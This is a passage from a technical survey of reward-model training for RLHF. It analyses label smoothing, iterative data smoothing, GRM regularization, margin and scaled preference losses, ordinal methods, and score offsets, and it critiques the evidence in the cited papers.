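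The same setting suggests why short training works. Starting from equal scores, one gradient step on the whole dataset gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with option 3. Option 1's net is 731 − 270 = 461, option 2's is −462, and option 3's is 1. Option 1 ranks first despite the misleading label because one comparison can move a score only a little.

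The drawback of this protection is that good but rare options rank too low. For example, an option with nine wins and no losses would rank below one with 55 wins and 45 losses. The result also applies only loosely to language models, where hardly any response appears more than a few times. A reward model generalizes through features that many responses share, so the nearest equivalent is that common features shift the scores early in training and rare ones later.

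### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy changes the labels as training goes on. Each pair starts with a label of 1, meaning that the response the labeler chose wins with certainty. Every epoch then has two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels, using the expected loss given above with the label in place of p.
2. Move each label toward the model's own prediction: new label = (1 − w) · old label + w · sigmoid(gap).

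The weight w sets how fast the labels move toward the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. They used 0.7 for language models. If the model gives the labeler's choice a 75% chance after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.825. If the model gives it only 10%, the label falls to 0.37, and training then treats the choice as more likely wrong than right.

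On a pair with a soft label, the push is the label minus sigmoid(gap). For the pair at 10%, it was 0.90 with the original label and is 0.27 after one relabelling. As long as the prediction stays the same, each relabelling multiplies the push by 1 − w, so with w at 0.7 the push falls to 30% of its original size in the second epoch, 9% in the third and about 3% in the fourth. Much of the method's effect could therefore come from weakening the later epochs. Ordinary training with a learning rate that fell at the same pace would test this, but Zhu and colleagues report no such run. The method also resembles a falling learning rate less closely under the Adam optimizer, which rescales small gradients.

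In their theory, the result depends on how often labelers have compared two options. When they have compared them many times, the scores change faster than the labels soften, and the gap between the scores approaches its true value. When they have compared them only once or twice, the label drifts to 0.5 before the scores have moved much, and the gap stays near zero. This requires the labels to move slowly compared with the scores of the common pairs. However, w was 0.001 in the simulations but 0.7 for the language models, and nearly every pair in the language-model data occurs only once. The theory therefore offers little more than intuition for the language-model results.

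Under the same theory, iterative data smoothing settles only when every label is 0.5 and every gap is zero. Running it indefinitely would therefore erase everything the model had learned, so it still has to be stopped in time. Zhu and colleagues also devised a version that keeps the original labels and gives less weight to pairs on which the model's predictions are uncertain. This version would stay at the true scores if it reached them, but in preliminary experiments it did worse than the first and still overfitted.

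In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, ordinary training overfitted, but test loss kept falling with iterative data smoothing. When the KL constraint was relaxed, the policy trained with iterative data smoothing reached the best true score. The plots show only one random seed.

The language-model experiments used Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset served as the gold model. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels contained noise. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with iterative data smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off.

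They then took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method and trained a 125-million-parameter policy against it with PPO. The gold score fell within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the ordinary reward model did worse even with early stopping. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training lost almost no test accuracy and the two methods had similar losses, yet the policies' gold scores still differed clearly. Small differences on held-out pairs can evidently matter a great deal in RL, though these experiments don't explain why.

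Several details of the setup favoured the method or made the contrast larger:

- The label noise followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Human errors also include shared habits, such as a preference for long answers. A model that has learned the habit will confirm those labels when it relabels the data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute to both problems.
- At the end of each epoch, they restored the best checkpoint so far, because a bad set of labels could harm the model. This alone keeps the validation loss from drifting upward, and they don't say whether they did the same in ordinary training.
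- The PPO settings left the policy unusually free. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the listed clip range, which limits each update, was 2. The common value is 0.2. If 2 isn't a misprint, the limit hardly applied.

The second step can help only if a model's confidence is related to how reliable a label is. Lin and colleagues found some evidence that it is. They took 512 training pairs from the same Anthropic dataset, sorted them by the gap between the scores a trained reward model gave the two responses, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half, and on those it agreed with the original label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it gave the same answer every time for fewer than 40%. However, the reward model had trained on these same pairs, so memorization may have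 widened some of the gaps.

### Label smoothing and hidden-state regularization

Label smoothing is simpler. It replaces every label of 1 with a fixed value slightly below it, such as 0.9:

loss = −0.9 · log sigmoid(gap) − 0.1 · log sigmoid(−gap).

A smoothed target of 0.9 gives the loss a finite minimum, at a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Beyond that gap, the loss pulls the scores back together. Smoothing does little about wrong labels. On a mislabeled pair where the model gives the labeler's choice a 10% chance, it reduces the size of the gradient with respect to the score gap from 0.90 to 0.80, and the gradient stays at 0.80 in every epoch until the model starts to fit the wrong label. Smoothing also uses the same target for every pair, so 0.9 is too high where annotators would split 75 to 25 and too low where they would all agree.

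*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) constrains what the network learns rather than changing the labels. The scoring layer of a new reward model starts with random weights, so early gradients through it can distort the hidden states, the internal vectors that represent the text, and make the model generalize worse. With only 8,000 training pairs, a model that trained all its features scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while a model that kept its features fixed and trained only the scoring layers scored 68.8%. The two scored about the same on a second outside test. With 400,000 pairs, the model with trained features was clearly better.

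Their method, the generalizable reward model (GRM), keeps the language model's word-predicting layer next to the scoring layer, so that both read the same hidden states. The loss becomes

loss = (1 − a) · Bradley-Terry loss + a · text loss,

where a is 0.01 by default. Yang and colleagues tried several text losses. The one they recommend rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability:

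text loss = −log sigmoid(0.1 · log probability of the chosen response).

For a response of more than a few words, the log probability is so far below zero that this expression is almost exactly a tenth of the ordinary loss for imitating text. That fits another result in the paper, where the ordinary imitation loss worked about as well with a weight of 0.001. The extra term penalizes ways of fitting the labels that make the hidden states less useful for predicting text, but it doesn't limit the reward gap.

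Yang and colleagues compared the methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside tests.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
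| 400,000 | Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Label smoothing lowered accuracy slightly in most columns. On the first RewardBench, with 40,000 pairs, it raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered the Gemma model's from 64.5 to 61.1. Nearly all of Mistral's gain came from the reasoning questions, and its safety score fell by seven points.

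GRM improved the results in every column, most of all on HHH-Alignment and with the smaller dataset. This fits the explanation that the extra term protects general features, which matter more when the test differs from the training data or the training data is scarce. The gain can't all come from GRM's scoring layer, which was larger than the ordinary model's in this table. With the same scoring layer, accuracy on the outside tests was lower when a was zero, and lower again when a was 0.1.

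For the RL experiments, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 pairs. The proxies selected the best of up to 405 responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy, and then trained that policy with PPO and no KL penalty. In best-of-n selection with 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM reached a gold score of 1.5 and the ordinary reward model reached 0.5. Under PPO, the gold score began to fall early with the ordinary reward model, but with GRM it rose along with the proxy score. When Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, most of the other methods overoptimized more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly.

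The gold model shared its base model and data source with the larger proxies, so agreement with it might overstate the benefit. In a comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-4o rated the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter GRM better on 73 of 100 prompts and the one trained with the ordinary reward model better on 21, with six ties. The policies were trained without a KL penalty, so the results show how the reward models behave under heavy optimization pressure, and the difference may be smaller in a normal run.

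Label smoothing did worse than the other methods in the same experiments. The gold score fell quickly while the proxy score rose, both in best-of-n selection and under PPO. This is partly because smoothing mainly controls the size of the gaps between scores. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so narrower gaps can't improve it unless the ranking improves too.

The label smoothing formula that Yang and colleagues print uses the same gap in both terms, but the second term should use the reversed gap. As printed, the formula reduces to 0.8 times the ordinary loss and does not stop the gap from growing indefinitely. This is probably a misprint, but if their code contained the same error, their results don't show how label smoothing performs.

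### Evidence from later work

*GRAM* (2025) found label smoothing critical for a generative reward model, which outputs its preference as a text label. The paper presents this as surprising because earlier work had found smoothing of little use for language models and sometimes harmful. Smoothing works in nearly the same way as for a scalar model, by moving some probability from the correct label to the others. But GRAM's model first trains on many response comparisons and then needs much less preference data for fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence for smoothing in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

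Soft labels alone don't make repeated passes safe. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, describes a Bradley-Terry reward model trained with soft labels. Its performance still suffered a "catastrophic collapse" on a second epoch over the same data, which Cohere attributes to memorization. A fixed soft label limits how wide the reward gap should be, but the model can memorize a target of 0.8 for a particular text as easily as a target of 1. Cohere trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then moved on to about 350,000 better ones. The first stage had a peak learning rate of 4e-5, well above the rates at which a second epoch helped in the sweep by Malik and colleagues. The report doesn't include a curve or the learning rate at which the collapse occurred, so the learning rate may have been part of the cause.

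Other researchers have used GRM more than iterative data smoothing. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) used GRM as one of two baselines for its own reward model, trained policies with PPO, and had GPT-4o compare them on 500 prompts. Each comparison was between the new method and a baseline, so the experiment didn't directly test whether GRM beats ordinary training. There still seems to be no independent test of iterative data smoothing on current models.

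Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from non-negative factors and add a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The aim is similar to GRM's, since a model with few active factors has less room to rely on incidental features such as length. They report that this reduces overoptimization, but the result comes from the method's own developers, as it does for GRM and iterative data smoothing.

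Only iterative data smoothing was designed to make more epochs possible. Yang and colleagues trained GRM and its competitors for two epochs each, so their results show that GRM is better after two passes, but not whether it could benefit from a third. With LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, and a learning rate of 1e-5, they found that validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and didn't improve in the third. Two epochs are therefore a reasonable starting point for a LoRA reward model. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model for only one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting.

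## Using the strength of a preference: margins and weighted losses

Annotators who compare two responses can also rate how much better the winner is. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores this rating, but the model can still recover some of the same information from how often annotators agree on similar pairs. If 95% of the labels on such pairs favour the same kind of response, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, compared with about 0.4 if only 60% do. When each pair has one label, the model has to pool many similar pairs to learn how large the gap should be. A rating gives a hint from a single pair, provided that strong preferences are the ones other people share.

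Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different. Their final helpfulness reward model correctly ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones.

Ratings are also noisy. In 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* had three to five annotators compare each pair on a scale with three degrees of preference in each direction and no option for a tie. The raw ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. (Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more.) The paper averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and the 22% that averaged to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, though some of that rise follows automatically from removing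 outliers. The cleaning also improved the reward model. Keeping the pairs with widely spread ratings lowered its score by one point on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in which a model has to score the better of two responses higher. Averaging all the ratings instead of the closest three lowered it by another 0.4.

### The margin loss and the scaled loss

There are two simple ways to put a rating into the loss. Both turn it into a number m, for example 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, from Llama 2, subtracts m from the reward gap:

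margin loss = −log sigmoid(gap − m).

The scaled loss, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced, multiplies the plain loss by m:

scaled loss = −m · log sigmoid(gap).

Scaling has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the dataset three times, so it changes how much the pair counts. A margin changes how far apart the pair's two scores should be. The table compares the losses for a pair that annotators rated "much better", so m is 3. The last three columns give the push, which is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap.

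| Reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Plain push | Margin push | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* uses these loss values to argue for scaling. At a gap of 1, the model has ranked the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still 2.127. The paper warns that such a high loss could move the model away from correct predictions. At a gap of −3, where the model is badly wrong, the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss.

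The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because training follows the gradient, not the loss value. At a gap of 1, the two losses have gradients of almost equal size, and both point in the right direction. Any harm would have to come indirectly, through weights that other pairs also depend on. A better reason to prefer scaling is that much of the margin loss's gradient comes from pairs the model already ranks correctly. With a margin of 3, a pair the model ranks correctly by three points still gets half as large a gradient as a pair it has backwards by three points, compared with a twentieth as large under scaling.

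The paper also argues that scaling the loss reduces the effect of wrong labels, because annotators are more likely to choose the wrong response when the two are close, and those pairs get the least weight. But a strong preference for the wrong response counts three times as much as it would without scaling, so the argument depends on such errors being rare.

The paper then compares the losses by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each one on the same 6,766 pairs. It repeats the comparison starting from a regression model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 by itself. The table shows the RewardBench averages.

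| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Scaling scored highest both times, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. In the first row, the margin model tied with the plain one overall, but the margin's effect varied widely by category. It raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8.

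These differences are small given how the researchers selected the models. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, evaluated four checkpoints from each run, and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. Choosing on the test benchmark inflates every score in the table, by different amounts. After someone pointed out that 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, the researchers removed them and retrained the best scaled model. Its score went from 93.7 to 93.3, which gives some idea of the noise. The paper's top score of 94.1 also came from a search on the benchmark. The researchers extrapolated the weights from the regression model through the scaled model, and chose how far to go by RewardBench score.

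### How a margin distorts the scores

With the plain loss, sigmoid(gap) estimates the share of annotators who would prefer the higher-scoring response. A margin breaks this link. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers A, the rest prefer B, and every label carries the same margin m. The average loss is

−p · log sigmoid(gap − m) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−gap − m).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

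p · sigmoid(m − gap) = (1 − p) · sigmoid(m + gap).

Writing u for exp(gap) and M for exp(m) turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p) · u² − (2p − 1) · M · u − p = 0.

For p = 75%, the positive solution is u = M + √(M² + 3). Without a margin, u = 3, so the gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The next table gives the fitted gap for several levels of agreement.

| Share preferring A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
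| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, training with m = 3 gives the pair a reward gap of 3.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap would mean that 98% of people prefer A. With KL regularisation and beta at 1, the ideal policy would favour A over B by 40 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

Dividing all the scores by a constant can't fully correct this, because the margin widens the gap by a larger factor for weak majorities than for strong ones. At m = 3, the gap is 2.3 times as wide as under the plain loss for a 90% majority, and nearly eight times as wide for a 55% majority. A 60% majority ends up with a wider gap than a 90% majority has under the plain loss. In practice, margins vary with the rating, and close pairs usually get small ones, which limits the effect. The effect returns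 when annotators give the same pair strong ratings in opposite directions.

The scaled loss avoids the problem if every label has the same weight, because the weight cancels and the gap stays at 1.10. If one side feels more strongly, the weights don't cancel. For example, if the 75% who prefer A call it "much better" and the 25% who prefer B call it "slightly better", the weighted vote is 9 to 1 and the gap settles at ln 9, or 2.2. The score then measures something closer to total intensity than to the chance of winning a vote, which may be what a developer wants.

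### Llama 2's ablation and Llama 3's reversal

In the best-documented test of margins, a 2023 ablation, Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin, with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings), and with large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Annotators' rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
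|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The gain was largest for the clearest pairs, 1.3 points with small margins and 1.6 with large ones. Touvron and colleagues consider those the pairs that matter most for improving the chat model. Tripling the margins added almost nothing on these pairs and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the closest ones. The average improved by half a point at most. The test set had 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so the standard error of a single average is at least 0.4 points. The three models ranked the same pairs, so the comparison between them is more precise than that, but the average gain is still small.

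In the same ablation, the test-set scores moved towards two clusters at the extremes, as the calculation above predicts, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and suggested work on calibration. They didn't train policies against the three reward models, so the ablation doesn't show whether the extra accuracy was worth the more extreme scores.

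A year later Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that the improvements diminished as the data grew, but gives no figures. The explanation is plausible, because with enough similar pairs a reward model trained with the plain loss can learn how strong a preference is from how often annotators agree. A change in how Meta used the ratings may also have contributed. For Llama 3, Meta used them to select data, training the reward model only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the closer ones. That left the margin with two levels to distinguish instead of four.

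Ratings also become less informative as a policy improves. Touvron and colleagues saw the share of "negligibly better" pairs rise sharply over successive batches while "significantly better" became rarer, because annotators were more often choosing between two good responses. "Negligibly better" pairs with a margin of zero are trained with the plain loss, so the margin loss on new data gradually approaches the plain loss.

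### Estimating strength without annotators

Most preference datasets have no strength ratings, and several papers have tried to estimate them with models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models on the same comparisons. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averages the result over the models. A clearly negative average contradicts the label, because it means the models on average score the rejected response higher. An average near zero marks the pair as ambiguous, and a large positive one marks it as clear. The paper then flips the contradicted labels, softens the ambiguous ones, or uses the average as a margin.

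Flipping a wrong label removes the large effect it would otherwise have on training, provided that the models' vote is right. The vote may be wrong, as may the relabelling in iterative data smoothing, because the models were trained on the labels they are judging and share the annotators' biases. If the annotators tend to prefer long answers, the models will vote to flip exactly those labels on which someone correctly chose the shorter one.

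The margins are harder to justify. Suppose again that 75% of annotators prefer A on a certain kind of pair, and that the first set of models has learned the correct gap of 1.10. Labels for A then get a margin of 1.10 and labels for B get −1.10, because the average gap in their favour is negative. The new model therefore fits the same 75-to-25 split with gap − 1.10 instead of the gap, and settles at a gap of 2.20, twice the original. The same doubling happens at every level of agreement, so in this idealised case the margins change the scale of the scores but not the ranking. Any gain in accuracy has to come from effects before training converges or from averaging out the errors of individual models. If the trainer flips the minority labels first, every label favours A and nothing stops the gap from growing.

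*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) also estimates the difference between two responses without asking annotators for it, and reports that adding this estimate as a margin makes the reward model more accurate. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) derives the margin for each pair from information already in the language model. The method is meant for subjective tasks such as role-play, where people often disagree and a fixed margin would most exaggerate the preferences held by only a slim majority.

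### Learning the size of each step

Margins and weights both require someone to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". In 2026 Afsharrad and colleagues proposed learning this from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model still computes a reward gap, and training also fits a set of thresholds that divide the range of possible gaps into intervals, one for each rating. The probability of a rating between two thresholds is

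P(rating) = sigmoid(upper threshold − gap) − sigmoid(lower threshold − gap),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's rating.

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and the gap between A and B is 2. The model then gives a 38% chance that the annotator will call A much better, 24% for better, 20% for slightly better, 11% for a tie, and 8% for any preference for B.

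This loss can pull scores together as well as push them apart. With these thresholds, the loss for a "slightly better" label is lowest at a gap of 1, where it is 1.41. It rises to 3.07 at a gap of 4, because a gap that large predicts a stronger rating. Under the plain, margin and scaled losses, a wider gap in the right direction always lowers the loss. Under this loss, that is true only for the strongest rating, which is one reason the method needs its penalty on large thresholds.

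They compared three versions of the method with three older ones. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds for both directions, and the asymmetric version learns them separately. The all-threshold version adds a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap. Among the older methods, soft labels replace each rating with a hand-chosen probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Averaging their results over the six combinations gives:

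| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric version had the best average on both benchmarks, but its lead over the best older method was only 1.7 points on one and 1.0 on the other. It came first in only three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. The other two ordinal versions did no better than a margin with fixed values. The results also don't settle the older question of whether margins or scaling work better. Scaling beat the margin in five of six cases on RewardBench but lost in four of six on RM-Bench.

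Each result comes from a single random seed and up to eight epochs of training, far more than most developers use. An experiment with corrupted ratings shows how much the scores can vary. Afsharrad and colleagues moved a growing share of the ratings one level up or down at random and retrained the symmetric model. Its average RewardBench score was 84.3 with clean ratings, then 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 as the share of shifted ratings rose from a quarter to all of them. One simple reading of this stability is that the benchmark score depends mostly on the direction of a preference and little on its exact strength. Replacing half of the ratings with random ones, which often reverses the direction, lowered the average to 75.7. Afsharrad and colleagues instead attribute the stability to the learned thresholds, which can absorb an annotator's bias, but the shifts went up and down equally often,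 so there was no consistent bias to absorb.

The paper also claims that its method makes errors much less severe. On RewardBench, a model trained with the plain loss ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, while the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The ordinal model did make fewer ranking errors, though this result comes from one run. Its errors are smaller partly because its scores are on a smaller scale. The penalty on the thresholds keeps all of its scores in a narrow range, while nothing limits the plain model's. Dividing the plain model's scores by seven would bring its average error close to 0.5 without changing any rankings.

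The paper's test of whether thresholds can be added after training has a similar weakness. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to finished margin, scaled and soft-label models, and compared the predicted ratings with the annotators'. On unseen pairs, the best of these models came within one level of the true rating 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinal model. But always predicting a tie would come within one level on about 55% of pairs, since about 22% of pairs in this dataset average to a tie and a further 33% to a slight preference, by the figures in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The older models did worse than that because the researchers fitted the thresholds on the training pairs, where five epochs of training had already inflated the reward gaps. On those pairs, the margin model came within one level 77.8% of the time. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would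 have been a fairer test.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to each response instead of to the comparison between two responses. Its model has no scoring layer. After the model reads a response, the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as the next word form a distribution over the response's quality. Training raises the probability that a digit drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. The final score is the average digit, so two responses' scores can't differ by more than 8, however long training runs. An otherwise identical 32-billion-parameter model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the paper's benchmarks.

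The paper then adds information about preference strength by using a label of good, normal or bad for each response. The model should put its probability on the digits 7 to 9 for a good response, 4 to 6 for a normal one, and 1 to 3 for a bad one, so a good and a bad response have to end up further apart than a good and a normal one. But under this restriction, the loss no longer distinguishes a 7 from a 9 once the two responses are in different ranges, so it stops pushing them apart. The researchers restore the push by widening the permitted combinations of digits into a triangle. Removing this step lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a test with verifiable answers.

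For role-play, where human annotators supplied detailed labels, the paper compares several methods on 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The overall score in the table is the average of pairwise accuracy and three measures of whether the model finds the best and worst responses.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
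| "BT Model - w/ Margin" | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal model | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The second method's name is misleading, because the method apparently multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference instead of subtracting a margin, so its gains of 0.7 and 1.6 points are evidence for scaling the loss. The ordinal model without quality labels was only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than this simple change to the plain loss. The quality labels added more, but they depend on good annotation. On general benchmarks, where an AI model supplied the labels and people made only simple corrections, they lowered the overall average for three of the four model sizes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes this drop to noise in those labels.

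### Evidence from trained policies

Nearly all of these gains are in ranking accuracy. The Llama 2 ablation did not go on to train a policy, and neither of the ordinal papers reports training one with its scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did train policies with its best scaled reward model, using PPO and a related algorithm, REINFORCE. It also ran PPO once with an older regression reward model. That policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 58.6 for PPO with the scaled reward model. But the two reward models differed in base model and training data as well as in loss, so the comparison can't show how much scaling contributed.

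It did compare the three losses in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for it and the starting policy's, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the gap between two such scores. Margins and weights enter this loss in the same way as before. The table shows the results on three tests in which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers.

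| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The paper concludes that scaling did best, but its tests show no clear difference between the losses with 6,766 training pairs. On AlpacaEval, the three DPO policies are within 0.7 points of each other, each with a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard they differ by 0.3 points, with confidence intervals of nearly three points on either side, and all three scored below the starting policy. Only MT-Bench shows a gap in favour of scaling, and the researchers had used that test to choose their checkpoints.

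How the annotators expressed their preferences mattered much more. The same dataset also has separate helpfulness ratings for each response, and subtracting one from the other gives a second measure of which is better and by how much. The two measures have a correlation of 0.90. But a plain DPO policy trained on the rating differences scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval and 47.7 on Arena Hard, while the policy trained on direct comparisons scored 40.4 and 52.8. This may be partly because a five-point rating scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still had a consistent favourite in 45.5% of cases.

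Some methods that use models to estimate preference strength have been tested in RL. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* ran PPO with its corrected reward models, and *Act-Adaptive Margin* reports better role-play from policies trained on its rewards. Both results come from the methods' own developers.

If the data includes strength ratings, scaling the loss is the easiest option to test. It adds one factor to the loss and leaves the reward gap close to its usual meaning. The scaled and plain losses should be compared on the same held-out pairs, with accuracy reported separately for each rating, because an average can hide higher accuracy on clear pairs and lower accuracy on close ones. Held-out log loss should leave out both the margin and the weight. Otherwise the margin model will look worse than the plain one even if it ranks every pair the same way. If the training set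 is large, another option is Llama 3's approach of dropping the closest pairs and keeping the plain loss, though Meta published no comparison to support it.

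## Fixing the zero point and scale of the scores

Because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores open, every reward model r belongs to a family of models with exactly the same loss,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) can be any number and can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward-model ensembles, point out that this freedom comes from training on comparisons. A model trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, doesn't have it, because the ratings fix the level of the scores.

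The loss does determine the scale, since the gaps between scores have to match how often people agree, at least until the model starts to memorize. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) measured how much the zero point and scale vary in practice. They reproduced the 2020 summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models and trained each reward model with four random seeds. The ± values in the table are standard deviations across seeds.

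| Reward model | Validation accuracy | Mean score | Spread of scores within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8B | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9B | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

Reward models trained with different seeds had nearly the same accuracy and spread of scores but very different average scores. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average varied more across seeds than the scores did within a single model.

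### Where the constant matters

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the ideal KL-penalised policy. The constant also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the mean score of the responses to each prompt. For example, scores of 4, 5, 6 and 9 have a mean of 6, so they become −2, −1, 0 and 3. Adding 100 to all four scores also raises the mean by 100, so the differences stay the same. Best-of-n selection is unaffected too, because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

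Scores cannot be safely compared across prompts, because the constant C(x) may differ between them. If a developer scores a large pool of responses and keeps the top 10% as training data, the filter may partly select prompts with a high C(x), whatever the quality of their responses. Comparing two policies by their average score works only if both answered the same prompts. Ensembles that take the minimum or median of several models' scores have a similar problem, because a model with a low constant for some prompt would supply the minimum for every response to that prompt.

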